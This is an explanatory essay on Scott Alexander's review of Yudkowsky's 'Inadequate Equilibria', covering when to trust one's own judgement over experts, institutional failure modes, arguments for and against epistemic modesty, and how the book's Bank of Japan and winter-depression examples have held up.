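# Scott Alexander's Review of Inadequate Equilibria: When to Trust Your Own Judgment over Experts

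## The book, the review, and how institutions can fail

*Inadequate Equilibria: Where and How Civilizations Get Stuck* is a short book by Eliezer Yudkowsky about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions in charge of a problem. Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI. MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promised the full text online in stages over two weeks, and MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) announced its release on 16 November. MIRI said the book "isn't about AI" but recommended it as an account of how its staff judge whether a project is promising.

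Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* appeared two weeks later, on 30 November 2017. Slate Star Codex was the blog of Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He and Yudkowsky both ask when you should trust your own reasoning over the consensus of people who know more than you. Alexander thinks the answer depends a lot on how institutions fail. If a large body of clever, well-funded specialists has studied a problem, an outsider who disagrees with them needs some reason to think they could have got it wrong. He liked the book's account of such failures much more than its later chapters, in which Yudkowsky attacks the habit of distrusting one's own judgement.

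Alexander describes two ways of handling a disagreement. Taking the inside view means weighing the evidence on the question and going with whichever side seems most compelling. Taking the outside view means noticing that most people in your situation feel just as right as you do and are wrong, and discounting your own feeling accordingly. A driver who feels above average can recall the surveys in which everyone else feels the same, and conclude that he is probably ordinary. (Forecasters use "outside view" more narrowly, for predicting from how similar cases turned out.)

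### The $20 bill

A $20 bill on the pavement may well be real. But if one has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, something is wrong with it, because thousands of people have walked past and any of them would have liked $20. Alexander applies the same reasoning to an uncle who buys Google shares because he has heard about the company's self-driving cars. Wall Street banks heard about the cars first, and they have enough money to keep buying until the shares are no longer cheap. The reasoning also applies outside finance, to a first-year biology student who thinks her textbook has led her to a Nobel-worthy insight about DNA. She should suspect a mistake before she has found one, since thousands of research biologists have read the textbook and want the prize.

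The argument can be extended until it seems to show that nothing can be bad. If health care cost far too much, an entrepreneur could open a cheaper hospital, take everyone's patients and grow rich. Nobody has, so health care must not cost too much. If scientists worked on the wrong things, a university or a government could fund better science, collect the Nobel Prizes and the patents, and shame the rest into copying it. Nobody has done that either, so scientists must be working on the right things. Alexander calls the book a work of theodicy, the branch of theology that asks how a good God could permit evil, with the market in God's place. Yudkowsky offers apparent counterexamples to the argument: a homemade light treatment for his wife's winter depression, the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy, and a faulty intravenous formula for infants.

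Yudkowsky's answer starts by distinguishing some properties that the $20 bill example conflates. A price is *efficient*, relative to you, if you cannot predict its errors, though it may still move sharply. For example, a share with a 30% chance of rising $10, a 20% chance of falling $15 and a 50% chance of not moving has an expected change of zero (0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15), so knowing those odds earns you nothing.

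An error is *exploitable* if someone who spots it can gain by acting on it, and many visible errors are not. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton's implied chance of winning was 60% on one betting market, PredictIt, and 80% on another, BetFair. In principle, a bettor could buy Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Donald Trump on BetFair for 20 cents, then collect a dollar if either won, a return of 25%. But the gap stayed open because nobody could gain much by closing it. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, US rules kept Americans off BetFair, and winnings were taxable. Yudkowsky calculated that buying Clinton shares on PredictIt would earn him little more than $30 in expected profit, so he didn't buy any.

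A system is *inadequate* if it leaves cheap, widely desired improvements undone because nobody in it can gain by making them. Yudkowsky treats this as a matter of exchange rates. If there is a known way to save 10,000 lives for $100,000 and nobody takes it, that part of society is inadequate at saving lives at that price. People in the system may still compete hard for grants, publications or promotion, so a newcomer with a better idea has no easy way in. The "proofs" about health care and science relied on the assumption that whoever makes an improvement gets the reward, and the book's three kinds of failure are ways that assumption can be false.

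### Decision-makers who gain nothing

Yudkowsky describes this failure as one in which the people who make a decision would gain little, or even lose, by making it well. Alexander widens it to any mistake that the people who notice it cannot profit from correcting, including mistakes in house prices. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back after the price falls. Nobody can do that with a particular house. If 10% of investors expect a boom and 90% expect a crash, the optimists bid against each other and set the price, while the pessimists can only stay away. Yudkowsky points out that overpriced houses can therefore be common, but underpriced ones should be rare, because anyone with money can buy a bargain.

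At a central bank, the problem can lie with a single committee. Only the Bank of Japan could change Japan's money supply, and Yudkowsky believed it was creating too little money. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander explains how the bankers could have kept this policy even if they all knew it was wrong. He scores four outcomes by how each would affect a banker's reputation, and admits that he invented the points.

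| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Low money (respectable) | +10 | 0 |
| High money (disreputable) | +10 | −10 |

The banker gets the same praise for success whether his peers consider his choice prudent or reckless. If he fails, he loses ten points for a choice they consider reckless and none for one they consider prudent.

Alexander gives no probabilities, but some illustrative ones show how much this distorts the banker's choice. Suppose low money brings a boom with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If high money brings a boom with probability *p*, its expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, which beats 4 only when *p* exceeds 0.7. At *p* = 0.65, high money scores 3, so a banker who cares only about his reputation sticks with low money, although switching would raise the country's chance of a boom from 40% to 65%. The distortion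 comes entirely from the −10 he gets if high money fails to bring a boom. If that score were zero, he would switch as soon as *p* passed 0.4, which is what the public would want.

Real central bankers presumably care about the economy as well as their standing, and any weight they give the economy lowers the threshold. The calculation shows how they could knowingly persist in an error, but not that they did. Still, the fear of blame may be hard to remove by decree. A commenter on the review passed on a second-hand story about a soccer team owner who told his manager to ignore conventional wisdom and promised to back him, but still could not get the team to go along. Another commenter offered the plausible explanation that the manager also has to think about his next employer.

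### Knowledge that cannot reach the people who need it

Share prices reflect expert knowledge because investors who are right attract more money to invest. When Warren Buffett picks stocks well, people give him their savings, and his judgement moves the market. Alexander imagines a law that forbids anyone to invest more than $1,000. Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan could each put $1,000 into underpriced Google shares, but the shares would stay underpriced. Experts could sell advice to everyone else, but so could frauds, and customers who can't judge stocks would struggle to tell the two apart.

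Economists call this a lemons problem, where a lemon is a car with a hidden defect. The seller knows whether his car is sound, but the buyer can't find out by asking, because every seller says yes. If a sound car is worth $10,000 but buyers offer only $8,000 because they fear getting a lemon, some owners of sound cars keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and more owners of sound cars leave the market.

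Yudkowsky thinks public indignation works the same way. Somebody who has found a deadly and fixable error must compete for attention with everyone else who is indignant about something, and saying that the error really matters doesn't help, because the others say the same about their causes. Alexander makes a rough estimate for the infant formula case. Of perhaps ten thousand affected parents, a tenth might look into the condition for themselves, and a tenth of those might be able to tell a sound warning from a false one about vaccines. That leaves a hundred people to move a federal regulator. The fractions are guesses, but tripling both yields only nine hundred.

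This explanation is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to justify dissent. If outsiders cannot tell real experts from frauds, then a reader persuaded by a critic of the medical establishment cannot tell which the critic is, just as the buyer cannot tell whether the car is good.

### Equilibria that nobody can leave alone

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour, but it need not be a good state. Alexander's example is Facebook, which he says, with some exaggeration, everybody hates. Each user stays because the others do, and anyone who starts a better network starts with no users. An assurance contract, a promise to leave that takes effect only once enough other people have signed, might let everyone leave together, but such contracts are hard to organise.

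There is now experimental evidence for such traps. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran incentivised experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms left the students better off. When the economists also counted the effects on people who stay off the platforms, the total effect on welfare was negative. They also found that some active users would prefer the platform not to exist. Their plain-language summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes people who feel compelled to take part. This supports half of Alexander's story, since it shows that some users want the platform gone but doesn't show that they have a better network ready and are unable to move to it.

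An established company is even harder to displace when it serves two groups and each will switch only if the other does. A new rival to Uber that hires twenty drivers can offer passengers a car within the hour at best, so the passengers give up, and then the drivers do too. A company can sometimes enter such a market by starting in one small part of it. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, began by gathering buyers and sellers in San Francisco. Yudkowsky argues that a later rival has a harder job because those people already use Craigslist.

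He also tells a fable about a magical tower that clearly stands for a university. Only people of at least average intelligence and some conscientiousness can enter it, and a visit takes four years off their lives. Employers start to prefer people who have been inside, then demand a certificate, and the owner of the gate can charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. When a cheaper tower opens, the most able applicants still choose the famous one because employers pay its graduates more, and employers pay them more because the most able applicants go there. An employer who recruits from the cheaper tower gets weaker candidates, and an able student who chooses it earns less.

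Yudkowsky's most careful example is a model of academic research in which every project needs an academic and a grantmaker. The academics want citations, and between them they will take up any visible project that yields two citations per day of work. Suppose first that the grantmakers care only about health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Academics seeking citations will neglect a project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar but hardly any citations. A single researcher willing to sacrifice citations can take it on, though, and the grantmakers will fund it. A second such researcher can take the next-best neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, so individual altruists can correct the system's failure one project at a time.

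Yudkowsky then changes the example so that grantmakers want prestige, which he measures in "microHawkings". Some grantmaker will always pay $50,000 for an association with Stephen Hawking, which works out to 20 microHawkings per dollar. If a project is worth 100 QALYs per dollar but brings neither citations nor prestige, an altruistic researcher cannot find a funder for it, because funders want prestige. An altruistic funder cannot find a qualified researcher either, because researchers want citations.

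The two altruists could find each other, but Yudkowsky says they probably won't. When he sets up the model, he says that academia is far worse at matching researchers to grantmakers than the stock market is at matching buyers to sellers. As an illustration, if one researcher in a hundred and one grantmaker in a hundred were altruists, and researchers and grantmakers met at random, only one meeting in ten thousand would bring two altruists together. Alexander classes this model as a case of knowledge that cannot reach the people who need it, but it fits better here because everyone in it can see the good project.

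### Aaronson's empty skulls

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book but doubted that most failures need such a complicated explanation. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he estimated that about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies ended at an "empty skull", a person who could have solved the problem alone, without making anyone worse off, and chose not to. His later essay *On blankfaces* offers a way to recognise such people by how they respond when told that a rule is absurd. An official who defends the rule may merely be mistaken, and one who agrees but says he lacks the authority to change it is stuck with it too. Aaronson objects to the official who ignores the argument, repeats the rule and seems to enjoy it.

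One Slate Star Codex commenter, poignardazur, answered the objection by arguing that stupidity cannot be the whole explanation, because competition normally replaces a fool with someone better. If the fool keeps his job, something must be shielding the institution from competition, and the book is about what that might be. Another commenter, actinide meta, said that a system one lazy or malicious person can break almost certainly will break, and that blaming the person is like blaming hackers for insecure software. The same commenter doubted the phrase "no cost to anyone", because a change that greatly benefits everyone else may still mean fifteen minutes of work for the official, or a small risk of having to explain himself to a superior. On that reading, many officials who seem stupid are decision-makers who gain nothing from making the change.

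The reply explains well why bad officials last. It is weaker as a response to Aaronson's claim that he and his friends would have behaved differently in the same job with the same incentives. But Aaronson's two-thirds figure counts only his own dealings with bureaucracies, and a commenter on his blog objected that Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with systems that know things, which differ from systems that process forms.

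The two diagnoses also differ in their use to an outsider, who can examine incentives and get some idea in advance of where errors will persist, whereas people usually discover an obstructive official by dealing with him. But Yudkowsky himself warns that anyone who relaxes their self-scepticism even slightly can invent a story about the incentives in almost any institution, and that the people who sneer at hedge fund managers still cannot double their money trading S&P 500 stocks.

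## The case for modesty and Alexander's objections to the book

Yudkowsky warns readers to distrust the incentive stories they invent, but his later chapters attack people who carry self-distrust much further. He calls their view modest epistemology. People who hold it are very hesitant to take their own reasoning at face value when an idea is new or other people disagree. Alexander thought Yudkowsky never seriously engaged with the reasons for this view, which are better than those chapters might suggest.

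### Why disagreement should move you

The mathematical argument for modesty starts from a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Two people have the same prior, meaning they would give the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence, and each then learns different things and revises. If their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

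A puzzle by Hal Finney shows how this can happen. Someone tosses two coins out of sight, then tells you how the first landed and your friend how the second landed. Both are heads, so you each put the chance of two heads at 1/2. Once you have both announced that number, you can both move to 1, because anyone who had heard "tails" would have announced 0. You don't reach this agreement by compromise, since averaging your first estimates would have left you both at 1/2.

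The conversation needn't be long, either. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two ideal reasoners, however much each knows, can very probably bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many bits.

Real people start from different priors and make mistakes when they revise their beliefs. The theorem still implies that if honest people with the same priors stay stuck in a disagreement, at least one of them has gone wrong, though it doesn't show which. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that people should therefore move their beliefs towards each other's. He points out that an all-knowing being would give almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1, but you don't become more knowledgeable by pushing your own probabilities to the extremes. He thinks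 deliberate convergence is the same kind of mistake, because it copies the result of good reasoning without doing the reasoning.

Gregory Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks, made a case for modesty in 2017 that doesn't need ideal reasoners. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers, equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. After they discuss whether a tree is an oak, Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 too, since neither has any better reason than the outsider to think that the other is the one who is wrong. If Adam stayed at 0.8 because he finds the leaves convincing, he would be counting them twice, since they are what led him to 0.8.

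Scoring the forecasts by squared error, where lower is better, also favors splitting the difference. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Beatrice (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they average 0.40, while 0.6 scores 0.36. In either case, the midpoint does better on average than picking one of them at random. It does worse than picking whichever of them is closer to the truth, and much of the quarrel over modesty is about whether people can tell when they are the one who is closer.

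The gain from averaging grows with the number of peers. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. When the other party is a body of experts, Lewis thinks you should give up your own estimate almost entirely, as someone with a sundial should defer to an atomic clock.

Averaging can go wrong, though, if people don't know which opinions already take others into account. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's view, and Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, another peer whose own view is 0.4, averages it with the two he hears and gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. The three original views average only (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53. Adam's view gets half the weight in Charlie's answer because Charlie counts it once directly and again as part of Beatrice's 0.6.

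The error gets worse as more people join. If seven more peers arrive, each of whom would have said 0.4 alone, and each averages that with every figure announced so far, they will all announce 0.6. All ten people will then have said that the tree is probably an oak, even though nine of them privately think it probably isn't and the ten original views average 0.44.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers. Your "credence by my lights" is based on your own look at the evidence, and your "credence all things considered" is also based on what everyone else thinks. Beatrice should tell Charlie the first, 0.4, and bet using the second, 0.6. This also answers the worry that if everyone were modest, nobody would examine anything for themselves. The economist Scott Sumner, whose criticism of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky adopted, already separates the two in roughly this way. He argues for his own theory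 to nudge his profession towards the truth, but thinks that if he were dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust defends a similar split with the example of a jury of 99 people who vote without conferring. A juror can admit that the majority is more reliable than she is and still vote by her own judgment, since the majority is reliable only because each juror votes that way. If each juror is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to 60% if the other 98 all copy the first juror.

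### Where the outside view works and where it breaks

Alexander's examples on Slate Star Codex are messier than the oak tree, because in most of them it isn't obvious who counts as a peer. His father used to get roped into time-share presentations and came out of each one convinced he needed to buy. The family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, and he would answer that the salespeople had explained why theirs had no hidden problems. In the end he turned the offer down, though he still found it convincing. The outside view works well here because a good salesman makes bad offers sound as attractive as good ones, so the father's conviction was almost no evidence that the offer was good.

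When Alexander was young, he read books about Atlantis and ancient astronauts and could not refute them. A few had good debunkings, but he had found those books as convincing as the rest. His sense of being convinced had failed in the cases he could check, so he concluded that the other books were probably bunk too.

The three Christs of Ypsilanti were schizophrenic patients on the same psychiatric ward who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded. At most one of them could be right, so at least two-thirds of the people in their position were wrong, and none had better evidence than the others. Alexander imagines how they might have defended their beliefs. One says the archangel Gabriel spoke to him, another says he saw the Holy Spirit descend as a dove, and each explains why the other's experience is the sort of thing a patient would hallucinate.

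The same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to evolution. About half of Americans believe in creation, so half of the people with an opinion are wrong, and a believer in evolution should apparently lower her confidence to 50%. She will want to reply that her side has the best biologists, but the creationist can reply that his side has the most pious people and those who know Genesis best. Both now belong to the group of people who think their own side is better qualified to judge, and half of that group is also wrong. Alexander thinks she should sometimes refuse to reason this way.

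But people also refuse when they shouldn't. Alexander often tells people that the media are biased and that tribal loyalty skews everyone's politics, and they agree. When he suggests that they should therefore be less certain of their own politics and read the other side, they say they get their facts from Vox, which backs everything up with real statistics and studies. The defender of evolution and the Vox reader both reply that their own side really does have the better evidence, so the reply alone doesn't show that she is right to make it and the Vox reader is not.

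Lewis can answer the evolution case by saying that the relevant peers are biologists, who nearly all agree. Yudkowsky objects that somebody has to choose the experts, and a religious believer can choose priests. He once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the defender answered, "Just no." Lewis is more consistent. He gives theism a credence of 0.1. He discounts the world's believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, but he doesn't go near zero because some very able people are religious. These adjustments seem reasonable, but Lewis has to use his own judgement to make them.

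Yudkowsky supports the point with an argument about dreams. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers often believe they are awake. If you may consider only the fact that you believe you are awake, and none of the details, you should put the chance that you are asleep at about one in three. He says a dreamer who rejected this reasoning would be mistaken, but that this is no reason for someone who is awake to accept it.

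### What Yudkowsky offers instead

His own advice is to spend most of your time on the object level, meaning the question itself, such as Japan's interest rates. He would have you spend less time on the meta level, where you ask how reliable you and the authorities are, and be even-handed when you do. He advises against developing special skills for judging your own judgements of reliability, because whatever you have learned about reasoning applies there too. He also advises considering that another person may be better than you at meta-rationality, the skill of judging how reliable people's reasoning is, if you have strong local evidence of it.

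He illustrates the last part with a mistake of his own. He wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs by writing a careful script for local discussion groups. His colleague Anna Salamon thought they should find some volunteers and improvise. He explained his reasons, and she understood them but still disagreed. He trusted his own judgement over hers and spent a couple of months on the script, which failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. He adds that the usual forms of modesty would not have helped, because he had the more impressive record at the time and there was no majority or mainstream to consult. Lewis's kind of modesty might have worked better, since it would have meant moving halfway towards a peer's view.

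Yudkowsky also gives two emotional reasons why modesty appeals to people. One is an excessive fear of failing in public. He recalls someone who liked physics but planned to become a nurse because nursing felt certain. The other is what he calls status regulation, the urge to put down anyone who claims more importance than their rank allows. An amateur who can improve on the standard treatment for winter depression has taken some of the status that the researchers were supposed to have. As evidence, Yudkowsky says he constantly hears people accused of overconfidence and hardly ever of underconfidence, although both are equally bad as errors about probability.

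His remaining complaint is that he hasn't seen modesty produce results. He says he would take it very seriously if he saw modest people outperform him and others, "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence."

### Alexander's objections

Alexander thinks great deeds are the wrong measure of modesty, because its purpose is to keep people from making harmful mistakes. He counts it as a success for modesty every time his father doesn't buy a time-share, but nobody writes a book about such successes. He compares Yudkowsky to an investment author who says you should always buy stocks because Warren Buffett did, then asks readers to name one person who became a billionaire by not buying any.

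Suppose a hundred people each stake $10,000 on a risky business. Five of them make a $100,000 profit and the others lose their stakes. Everyone who got rich ignored the odds, but the group lost $450,000 overall. If the five winners had each made $300,000, the group would have gained $550,000. So a list of successful immodest people is very weak evidence about whether immodesty is a good strategy. Alexander's objection removes Yudkowsky's evidence, but it doesn't show that modest people do better overall.

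Yudkowsky also makes a claim about blunders in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion. He writes that he knows of no overconfident person who was rescued by modesty and then became a more effective member of society. That standard still requires effectiveness, so it would exclude Alexander's father, who merely kept his money. Alexander is less fair when he calls these chapters a "hit job" on the outside view. Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for repeated tasks, citing students who expected to finish an assignment ten days early, finished one day early, and said they usually finished one day early. He opposes using it where the cases differ in ways that matter.

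Alexander considers the claim that John, who has never taken a maths class, has probably not proved that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). He argues that we say this because people like John are nearly always wrong, not because John's status is too low for him to be allowed a proof. When the same reasoning leads someone to dismiss a good idea, Alexander thinks a simpler explanation than status is that they have misapplied a heuristic that usually works.

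His explanation can also account for the lopsided accusations, if overconfidence is the more common or more harmful mistake. One way to test the two explanations is to see how people respond when they learn that a prestigious institution has a poor record. People moved by rank should keep deferring to it, while people following a rule of thumb about accuracy should stop. Neither man offers evidence about which happens. In any case, Yudkowsky concedes that a bad motive for holding a view doesn't make the view false.

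Alexander's other complaint is about the book's intended audience. Yudkowsky tells his readers that if the average person were like them, the world would look extremely different, so they need not adjust towards the average. He promises to withdraw the claim if more than 30% of the world's population reads the book. Alexander thinks the claim is probably true, but compares the advice to a financial guide, sent only to Warren Buffett, that recommends "always buy lots of stocks". The advice may suit Buffett, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether they are Buffett.

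Yudkowsky's partial answer is that a crackpot can misuse any advice about reasoning, so it makes no sense to reject good advice on the crackpot's account. He compares this to a saying among programmers that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the book, but it doesn't help a reader who wonders whether he is the crackpot. Yudkowsky proposes some signs of good reasoning, such as knowing about biases and practising against them. These may not be enough, since, as the economist Robin Hanson objected, he gives no data showing that they correlate with being right. Alexander compares his own unease to the brain-in-a-vat problem. He doesn't believe he is a brain in a vat, but it bothers him that a real one would think the same thing for the same reason.

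### The regress and Ben Pace's reply

The joke about Buffett rests on a regress. You should trust your own opinion over a large institution's only if certain conditions hold, but then you have to decide whether to trust your opinion about whether they hold. If that depends on further conditions, the same question arises about those. Yudkowsky stops after the third level because he thinks nothing new happens beyond it. Alexander objects that stopping there works only for people whose judgement is already good.

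Modesty faces a regress too. Lewis admits that most of the experts he might consult reject modesty as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. To avoid this, he exempts modesty itself from his modesty, a solution he calls inelegant. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, tries to do without the exception. He imagines Modini, a student who lowers her confidence whenever she has evidence that she may be reasoning badly. She meets more experienced students who think that rational people trust their own minds and ignore such evidence. Since they are probably better philosophers than she is, she comes to doubt that modesty is rational, but she stays modest. Christensen argues that this can be a rational way to believe, though he rejects the defence that she expects her modest beliefs to be more accurate. If even a defender of modesty needs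 such an elaborate argument to answer the regress, the regress is no reason to prefer modesty to Yudkowsky's view, though it still counts against Yudkowsky's confidence that he has settled the matter.

In a comment on the review, Ben Pace replied that the book does offer a way out, which is to experiment, and that you would find out whether you are Jesus the same way. You can't know in advance how good a field's experts are, so you make bets and see how you do. If you bet that an education start-up would fail because the education market was already working well, and it succeeded, you should trust the outside view less in that field.

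He had in mind *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, in which Yudkowsky describes both underestimating and overestimating doctors. Yudkowsky once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage when she was having her first migraine. He expects that every nurse they spoke to recognised it. A dermatologist also treated his dandruff as eczema. Eight years later, he read online about a fungus that commonly causes dandruff and got rid of it with an imported shampoo. He concluded that he should check his doctors' advice and that he shouldn't trust himself either.

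A track record stops the regress in practice, because the results don't depend on your opinion of your own judgement. But it takes a lot of bets to distinguish skill from luck. Someone who wins 12 out of 20 even-odds bets against the experts could have done at least that well by luck about a quarter of the time. For 60 out of 100, the figure is about 3%. Even a good record may not justify much independence from the experts. Readers debating these chapters cited Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, in which some people beat the average forecaster year after year but hardly any reliably beat the group's pooled forecast. This suggests that a person can learn that she is better than most of her peers and still do best by averaging her views with those of other good forecasters.

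In the conclusion, Yudkowsky advises betting on everything "where you can or will find out the answer," and he suggests looking for answers that arrive within a minute or a week. Someone who disputes a central bank's policy may wait years for a single result, and economists may then disagree about its cause. Many philosophical questions never produce a result. A good record on quick questions is some evidence that a person will do well on slow ones, but she has to judge for herself how far it carries over, and she can't check that judgment by betting.

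## How the book's examples have held up

Yudkowsky's examples are bets of this kind, and the results of some are now known. Alexander's review retells the examples of the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, lights for winter depression, and the intravenous formula for infants. There are three things to check in each case: whether the institution was wrong, whether the outsider's remedy was right, and whether the outsider found the remedy himself or picked the right expert to believe.

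### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan began as a footnote in a report that needed a growth rate for a fully developed economy. He refused to use Japan's because he thought tight money was holding its economy back. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since an ageing population or heavy regulation might also explain the slump. Less than a month later, the bank's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of falling output. Retelling the story on Slate Star Codex, Alexander writes that the economy "instantly improved".

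Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the book's Bank of Japan example against official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over the bank. The article that Yudkowsky cites for the policy's success contains no data on real GDP and mostly discusses unemployment, where Barnett also found it hard to see much effect. Japan had no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%. Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money. He objects that the book presents the growth figures as confirmation when they aren't.

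Yudkowsky had adopted his criticism of the Bank of Japan from Sumner, who replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner said there was a lot of evidence that Kuroda's policy had raised nominal GDP (output not adjusted for inflation). Share prices had reacted as if investors expected more growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Growth in the working-age population had also slowed sharply, so a steady trend in output may be a sign that the policy helped. But Sumner thought Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions of dollars" was excessive.

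Barnett's figures, which show no jump in growth, are strong evidence against a very large mistake by the bank but weak evidence against a modest one. Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year. If tight money kept output 2% below its potential, Japan lost about $100 billion a year, or $2 trillion over twenty years. Ending the mistake would bring a one-time 2% gain in output, perhaps spread over four years at half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to see on a graph. A recovery from a 10% shortfall would show clearly.

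Another reply was that nobody had tested the policy Yudkowsky wanted, because inflation barely rose. Barnett partly sympathized with the view that the bank didn't go far enough, since nominal GDP grew by only about 2% a year from 2013 to 2017 and real GDP by about 1%. He still thought that if the old policy had been costing trillions, even a partial change should have had noticeable effects. The reply also does little to defend the book, because Yudkowsky presents Japan as the rare case in which a government took his advice and the results showed he was right.

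The Bank of Japan probably did keep money too tight, and loosening it probably helped somewhat. But Yudkowsky didn't discover this. He says economics blogs taught him which critics to trust, and while writing the book he found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. One early reader pointed out that someone modest about their own judgment could have reached the same conclusion by siding with economists who had good track records. Yudkowsky would answer that his point was that the bank kept making the mistake despite the criticism. The example supports that claim better than it supports trusting an amateur's own economics.

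### Light for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a small light box hadn't helped, but a stay in sunnier Chile had. Yudkowsky concluded that she needed more light than the box gave. He spent about $600 to put 65 LED bulbs, each as bright as a 60-watt incandescent bulb, in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They improved less in 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

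Yudkowsky had found no published study of the idea, although researchers had tried something similar. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life*, from 2011, describes brightly lit rooms that the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm designed for hormone experiments and that researchers later adapted for treatment studies. Yudkowsky's version was for the home, where a patient could spend much of the day under the lights.

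The book led to a randomised trial of this version. In their announcement, *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, the researchers thanked Yudkowsky for inspiring the study and helping them find funding. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) assigned 62 people to spend either at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home or 30 minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux box, for four weeks.

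A lumen measures the total light a lamp gives out, and a lux is one lumen per square metre of the surface it falls on. If 100,000 lumens fell evenly on a floor of 20 square metres, the brightness would be 5,000 lux, half that of the box. But six hours at 5,000 lux is six times as much light as half an hour at 10,000.

Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts, which is evidence against the bright room being much better for the typical patient. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage. With about 31 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. *BioClock*, the protocol for another light-therapy trial, reports effects of 0.60 to 1.08 standard deviations for bright light in earlier studies. So the trial could reliably detect the room's advantage over the box only if it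 was about as large as bright light's advantage over the comparison treatments in those studies.

Among the people in bright rooms, those with more light improved more, and Sandkühler and colleagues think a brighter version would probably work better. But this result was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to different brightnesses. There is also some evidence that brightness isn't the only factor. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that 750 lux of bluish white light worked as well as 10,000 lux of standard white light.

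None of this quite tests Brienne's case, because the trial enrolled people with winter depression in general, and ordinary light boxes had already not worked for her. Many patients don't recover with bright light. In one trial described in *BioClock*, 61% of patients recovered with bright light and 32% with dim light, so 39% were still ill after the real treatment. If a box and a bright room each helped 60% of patients, they would look equally good on average, but the room would be worth trying after the box only if it helped some people the box didn't. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to recruit people whom boxes hadn't helped and give only some of them bright rooms.

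A newer trial won't settle this either. In *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) plan to compare a standard light box with six hours a day of room light whose parallel beams imitate sunlight. The paper is a protocol, so it has no results. The trial also excludes anyone who has had light therapy in the previous four months, which would rule out many of the people who have recently tried a light box without success.

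Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky had come up with a better cure than the research establishment was recommending. The trial doesn't support this for the average patient. Yudkowsky was more careful. He said he would be "moderately surprised" if the lights worked reliably, but he thought they would work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that had resisted treatment. Brienne's recovery might have been a coincidence, though her smaller improvement under fewer lights makes that somewhat less likely. Either way, it was sensible to spend $600 on an experiment that was easy to stop. The lights are the only one of the three remedies that Yudkowsky devised himself.

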